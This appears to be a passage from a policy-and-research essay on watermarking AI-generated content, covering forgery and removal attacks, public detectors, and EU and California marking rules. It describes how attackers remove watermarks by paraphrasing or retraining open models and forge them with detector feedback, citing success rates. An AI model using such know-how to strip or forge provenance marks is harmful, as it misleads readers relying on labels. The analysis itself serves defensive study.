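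Some forgeries are outside its scope. An attacker can insert a "not" into a genuine answer, and the detector will still find only the original key. Other attacks forge a Tree-Ring watermark from a single marked picture. A person can also trigger several keys innocently by combining passages from different genuine answers. The October 2026 version therefore recommends reporting such a text as needing review, rather than as "inauthentic", the verdict in Lukas's talk.

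The defence works best if the detector is private. A forger with a 26% success rate needs about four attempts for each accepted forgery, but cannot tell which attempt worked without access to the detector. Publishing all of them risks exposing the campaign, because the provider can spot attempts that trigger several keys. A public detector would let the forger discard those attempts before publishing.

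A public detector helps attackers more when it returns more detail. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who had not learned the watermark in advance. Their forgeries succeeded at most 1.1% of the time when the detector returned only yes or no, but up to 78.6% of the time when it returned a score for every token. Milis and colleagues propose marking each text with two keys and publishing only one. An attacker who uses the public detector then disturbs one key's signal more than the other's, and the provider can check for that imbalance.

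### Proposals that remain untested

Lukas has suggestions for preventing removal but no comparable defence against it. Paraphrasing disrupts the red-green watermark because it changes the words that determine each green list. A semantic watermark labels a whole sentence by its meaning, so a paraphrase that kept the meaning would also keep the label. One of the twelve watermarks in the 2026 monitoring experiments was semantic, but those experiments tested whether an observer could identify accounts, not whether an attacker could remove the watermark. A semantic watermark could also make forgery by small edits easier, if a sentence keeps its label after someone changes a crucial word.

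Lukas also suggests training watermarks against known paraphrasers and automating the process so that attack and defence improve together. A watermark that withstands known paraphrasers might still fail against a new one.

MBZUAI's article also mentions the possibility of marking a model's reasoning steps instead of its final answer. That might help when the verifier can see the reasoning, but it would do little for an essay or a social media post, where the verifier usually has only the finished text.

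Other groups are trying to make watermarks resist both removal and forgery. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) describes a trade-off in how many preceding words determine each word choice. With fewer words, the watermark survives editing better, but an attacker can more easily work out its pattern and forge it. The paper's scheme lets several words in the same window support detection independently, so the signal can survive even if some of them are lost.

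## What governments and companies expect of watermarks

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would develop robust ways to show when audio or visual content was AI-generated, using watermarks, provenance records or both. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on labelling such content. The companies' promises were voluntary, and the order did not require private companies to watermark anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Binding rules came from the European Union and California, and took effect in August 2026.

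In the 2023 paper on image watermarks, Lukas and colleagues cite the executive order as a sign that detecting deepfakes had become a government aim. In the September 2025 talk, Lukas spent two slides on SB 942, the California law, and highlighted its requirements for a free public detector and a robust label that users can see. The slides describe the law but include no opinion of it.

### The rules in December 2026

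Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that a machine can detect. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Cobalt, providers need not mark content that was already circulating before August.

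The Act leaves the choice of method open. Six independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary code that fills in the details, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The European Commission has accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though signing it is not conclusive evidence. The Commission reports that the code had about 190 signatories by the end of July. A provider that uses another method must convince the national authorities that the method is adequate.

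California's SB 942 applied to generators with more than a million monthly users and required providers to offer an optional visible label. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, removed both the user threshold and the visible label requirement, according to the bill text published by CalMatters (2026). Lukas's slides are therefore out of date on these two points, but the law still requires a hidden mark and a free checking tool.

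| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Content that providers must mark | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video |
| Type of mark | Under the code, usually signed metadata and a watermark | A hidden disclosure, with the method left open |
| Required strength | Robust, as far as technically feasible | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible |
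| Checking tool | Free; providers may restrict access for plain text | Free; providers may limit access to prevent misuse |

### Why the EU code asks for two marks

Bontcheva and colleagues accept that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements for most content, so signatories use both metadata and a watermark in the content itself. Metadata is a record attached to the file, which the provider signs digitally so that any later change to the record can be detected. Text that someone can copy out of a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough there. Very short text needs no watermark.

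Metadata can hold a lot of information, but it disappears when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark stays with the content but has room for only a short message, and in Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests longer messages reduced image quality. California's law requires the hidden disclosure to give the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, which is easy to put in metadata but hard to fit into a few dozen hidden bits. The law allows the mark to link to a permanent website instead, and TechInformed describes a similar industry approach, in which a watermark helps a checker find a full record stored elsewhere.

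A second mark is good protection against accidents. Suppose metadata survives half of ordinary sharing and a watermark survives 95% of it. If the two fail independently, both disappear only

$$0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025,$$

or 2.5% of the time. The multiplication stops working when someone sets out to remove both. That person can lose the metadata with a screenshot, after which everything depends on the watermark. The code's second layer therefore does little to answer Lukas's experiments, which attacked the watermark directly.

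The code's position on alternatives to watermarks is fairly close to Lukas's. Bontcheva and colleagues allow providers to keep logs of output, or fingerprints (compact records of individual pieces of content, unlike the model fingerprints in Lukas's early work), but only as optional extras. They mention the same privacy and cost drawbacks that Lukas raises. They also judged passive detectors, which the code calls forensic, too immature to meet the Act's requirements.

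### Labelling ordinary output or stopping deceivers

Supporters of these laws make a fairly modest case for them. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the office of Senator Josh Becker, who is behind the California law, argues that provenance information gives voters and journalists another way to check where content came from, but concedes that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud. Becker wants people to have better information and decide for themselves whom to trust. The law firm DLA Piper, in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), compares the EU scheme to hallmarks on silver and calls a mark "one honest signal among many".

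On this view, a watermark works if it labels most of the content made by people who aren't trying to hide anything. Lukas's papers start instead with an untrustworthy user who wants to misuse the generator without being caught. The two views can lead to opposite judgments of the same detector. For example, 10,000 pictures from one generator might reach a social network, including 100 from people who have attacked the watermark. A detector that catches 99% of the untouched pictures and 6% of the attacked ones will find 9,807 in total, a success rate of 98%, but it will miss 94 of the 100 attacked pictures.

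A regulator could reasonably be pleased with the 98%. Lukas has said that watermarks are still useful despite their failures, and the talk's distinction between everyday users and highly capable actors is consistent with this kind of success. But the 98% is not evidence that the system catches deliberate deception. A politician who presents the law as a defence against election deepfakes needs the second number.

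The rules also don't cover some deceptive content, even if nobody attacks a watermark. Bontcheva told Euractiv that watermarking reduces text quality only in very short passages, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussions with major providers, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Many scam messages and social media comments are shorter than that. California's marking duty does not cover text at all.

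Marking everything creates a different problem, because readers can tell little from a mark alone about whether anyone is being deceptive. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that its model Claude may leave a mark on text that a person wrote and then asked Claude to proofread or translate. The company marks output from supported models worldwide, so this affects users outside the EU too. A reader who treats every mark as a sign of fakery would misjudge an accurate press release that someone had translated with Claude.

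Everyday users may also become determined to remove watermarks. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence, summarised by Uuk, that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. That gives an ordinary advertiser or blogger a reason to remove the mark. Lukas's case for watermarks as a deterrent to everyday users is weaker if those users want to remove them, because they can already do so easily for text with an ordinary chatbot.

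Labels also have to reach the reader. The EU code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to let users inspect provenance information. Two measurements would show what the laws achieve: the share of AI-generated content that still has a detectable mark when people see it, and the same share in confirmed cases of fraud or impersonation. If the first is high and the second low, the laws are getting ordinary content labelled without catching much deception.

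### What "robust" means

Lukas considers a watermark robust only if it withstands an attacker who knows the method and prepares for it. The EU code addresses both accidental damage and deliberate attacks but sets different tests for each.

Signatories have to make sure that detection survives accidental damage from what the code calls typical processing, which includes compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, changes of file format, and printing and scanning. They also have to assess how well their marks resist deliberate copying, removal, regeneration and modification, and they choose which threats are plausible for their content. The code doesn't require marks to defeat an adaptive attacker. Until the EU endorses common benchmarks, providers may use their own tests, and bringing in independent experts is optional.

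This is close to a practice Lukas has criticised, in which a watermark's designers also choose the attacks used to test it. One improvement is that a regulator can ask to see the documentation and gain access to the marking and detection systems. But a provider could document many weak attacks. The five image watermarks that Lukas and colleagues broke had withstood seven ordinary distortions, several of them on the code's list.

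For text, even the ordinary changes a watermark should withstand are demanding, because the code treats paraphrasing and repeated translation as typical processing and not as attacks. Anthropic, a signatory, acknowledges that a mark may be undetectable after heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation. That alone probably doesn't put the company in breach, because the code requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. This limit makes the duty realistic, but it also means that a watermark Lukas would not call robust can count as robust under the law.

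The legal standard depends on the state of the art, which affects how research like Lukas's can be used. An experiment that breaks every available watermark might seem to show that providers are failing in their duty, but a provider could use the same experiment to argue that nothing better is feasible. A practical watermark that survives strong attacks would raise the legal standard, because it would change the state of the art.

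California's phrase "extraordinarily difficult to remove" sounds stricter. On its own, it would hardly describe an image watermark that an individual can remove with less than an hour of computing. But the law limits the requirement to what is feasible, and the legislature's findings in SB 1000 refer to information resilient to "common transformations", which suggests cropping and compression more than adaptive attacks. A court could plausibly adopt either the stricter or the looser reading. A required public benchmark with at least one adaptive attack, run by people who did not design the watermark, would give providers and courts a clearer standard than either phrase.

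### Whether robust watermarks are possible in principle

How much the feasibility qualifier matters depends partly on a theoretical dispute. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues argued that strong watermarking is impossible if an attacker can judge whether an answer is still good and can make small random changes that often enough leave it good. A long series of acceptable changes gradually turns the marked answer into what amounts to a random pick from all the good answers to that prompt, regardless of the starting answer. A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of such answers would flag this one about 1% of the time, so the attacker has removed the watermark without losing quality.

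The argument is powerful because it applies however the watermark works, but it depends on how fast the changes erase the starting point and how reliably the attacker can judge quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) tested both on text. Traces of the original survived far longer than the theory allows, automatic judges often misjudged the edits, and the attack usually failed. The paper concludes that watermarks are more robust in practice than the theory implies.

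That is a good reply to the claim that removal by this route is inevitable, but it does not show that the watermarks Lukas tested are robust. The tuned paraphrasers of Diaa and colleagues rewrite a passage as a whole, so they are not hindered by the slow progress of small random edits. Their success against particular watermarks does not establish the impossibility result either. In his slides, Lukas cites *Sandcastles in the Storm* and leaves open which assumptions would make robustness possible. This is more cautious than claiming that watermarks cannot work or that the impossibility result does not matter.

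It also puts Lukas near the middle of the field. *SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Lukas's slides cite for the definitions of robustness and unforgeability, describes watermarks as useful but not a complete solution. The EU code requires several methods for much the same reason. Lukas contributes evidence of how few resources an attacker needs to make the watermark fail.

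### Openly released models

The rules are weakest for models that anyone can download. As the *PTW* tests showed, someone who has the parameters can easily remove the watermark.

The EU code makes some allowance for this. Signatories generally have to prohibit users from tampering with metadata, but for free and open-source systems they need only say in the documentation that users should leave it alone. The code also acknowledges that a provider cannot always protect a signing key on a machine it does not control. It encourages model providers to build in watermarks that companies using their models can rely on. A company building an honest product on an open model can then keep that watermark instead of designing its own, but the watermark gives no protection against a user who modifies their own copy of the model.

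California relies more on licences. A provider has to tell licensees about their obligations. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the model so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives the notice has to fix the model or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. The provider has no duty to look for violations. These rules could be effective against a registered business, but they would not reach somebody who downloaded the parameters anonymously, and ending that person's licence would not delete the copy.

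Removing the million-user threshold brings many more developers under the law, including small ones. California also regulates websites that offer downloadable models, as National Law Review explains, and their additional duties begin in January 2027. Regulators can find a hosting site much more easily than an individual user, but the site can check a model only as it was uploaded, and people can modify it afterwards or share it elsewhere.

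So the duty can improve the labelling of content from open models, but it may not make those labels hard to remove. This is an inference from Lukas's generator experiments, which used older image generators and one family of watermarks. If a watermark survived retraining by an attacker who had the model's parameters and a modest amount of clean data, that would be strong evidence against this inference.

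### Public detectors

A label is of little use to the public if only the provider can read it. The EU code therefore requires free detection tools, open to everyone when the public may encounter the content. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers get unlimited free use. California also requires a public tool that works through both a website and a programming interface.

Lukas's attack experiments mostly assume that the attacker cannot use the provider's detector. The talk's slides call this attacker "offline" in both the removal and the forgery settings. The same slides list a public detector among California's requirements, but they do not cover how access to one would affect the security results. Access cannot make the attacker weaker, because an attacker is free to ignore the detector. It may not add much for removal, since the offline attacks were already very successful.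 But it would show the attacker which attempts had worked, which would help someone who cannot tolerate even a few failures.

The danger is greater for forgery, and it depends on what the tool reveals. Milis and colleagues found that a detector that gives a score for every token helped forgers far more than one that gives only a yes or no. The EU code permits providers to report what proportion of the content is AI-generated and where the changes are. Such detail would help an editor looking at a photograph with one altered corner. A map of changes in an image differs from a score for every token, but it also gives an attacker more information than a single verdict. Bontcheva and colleagues recommend different levels of access for detailed results, mainly to avoid confusing the public, and the forgery experiments add a security reason for doing so.

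Both sets of rules let providers protect their detectors. The EU code recommends limits on how often someone can query the detector, and California lets providers restrict access in response to demonstrable security risks or to prevent misuse. But query limits work only when the detector is an online service. The code also allows a provider to release the detector as software or as a public specification, and anyone can query a downloaded program as often as they like. If the watermark relies on a single secret key, a complete offline detector may also expose that key or something equally useful to a forger.

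For plain text, the code lets providers restrict detection to verified experts for now, because the results are less reliable. Anthropic limits its text detector to eligible organisations and some business customers, while anyone can use its tool for checking the signed metadata in files. Restricting access reduces the risk of attack, but a reader who wants to check a suspicious article has to rely on someone with access.

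Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which will require them to open their systems further. One option is a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use. An attacker could also read it to learn which provider's watermark to expect, although Lukas's adaptive attacker already knows that. A useful experiment would give the same attackers the same marked content with no detector, with a detector that gives yes-or-no answers to a limited number of queries, and with one that gives a detailed report. Comparing their success at removal and forgery would show how much public access weakens security and which details a provider can safely publish.
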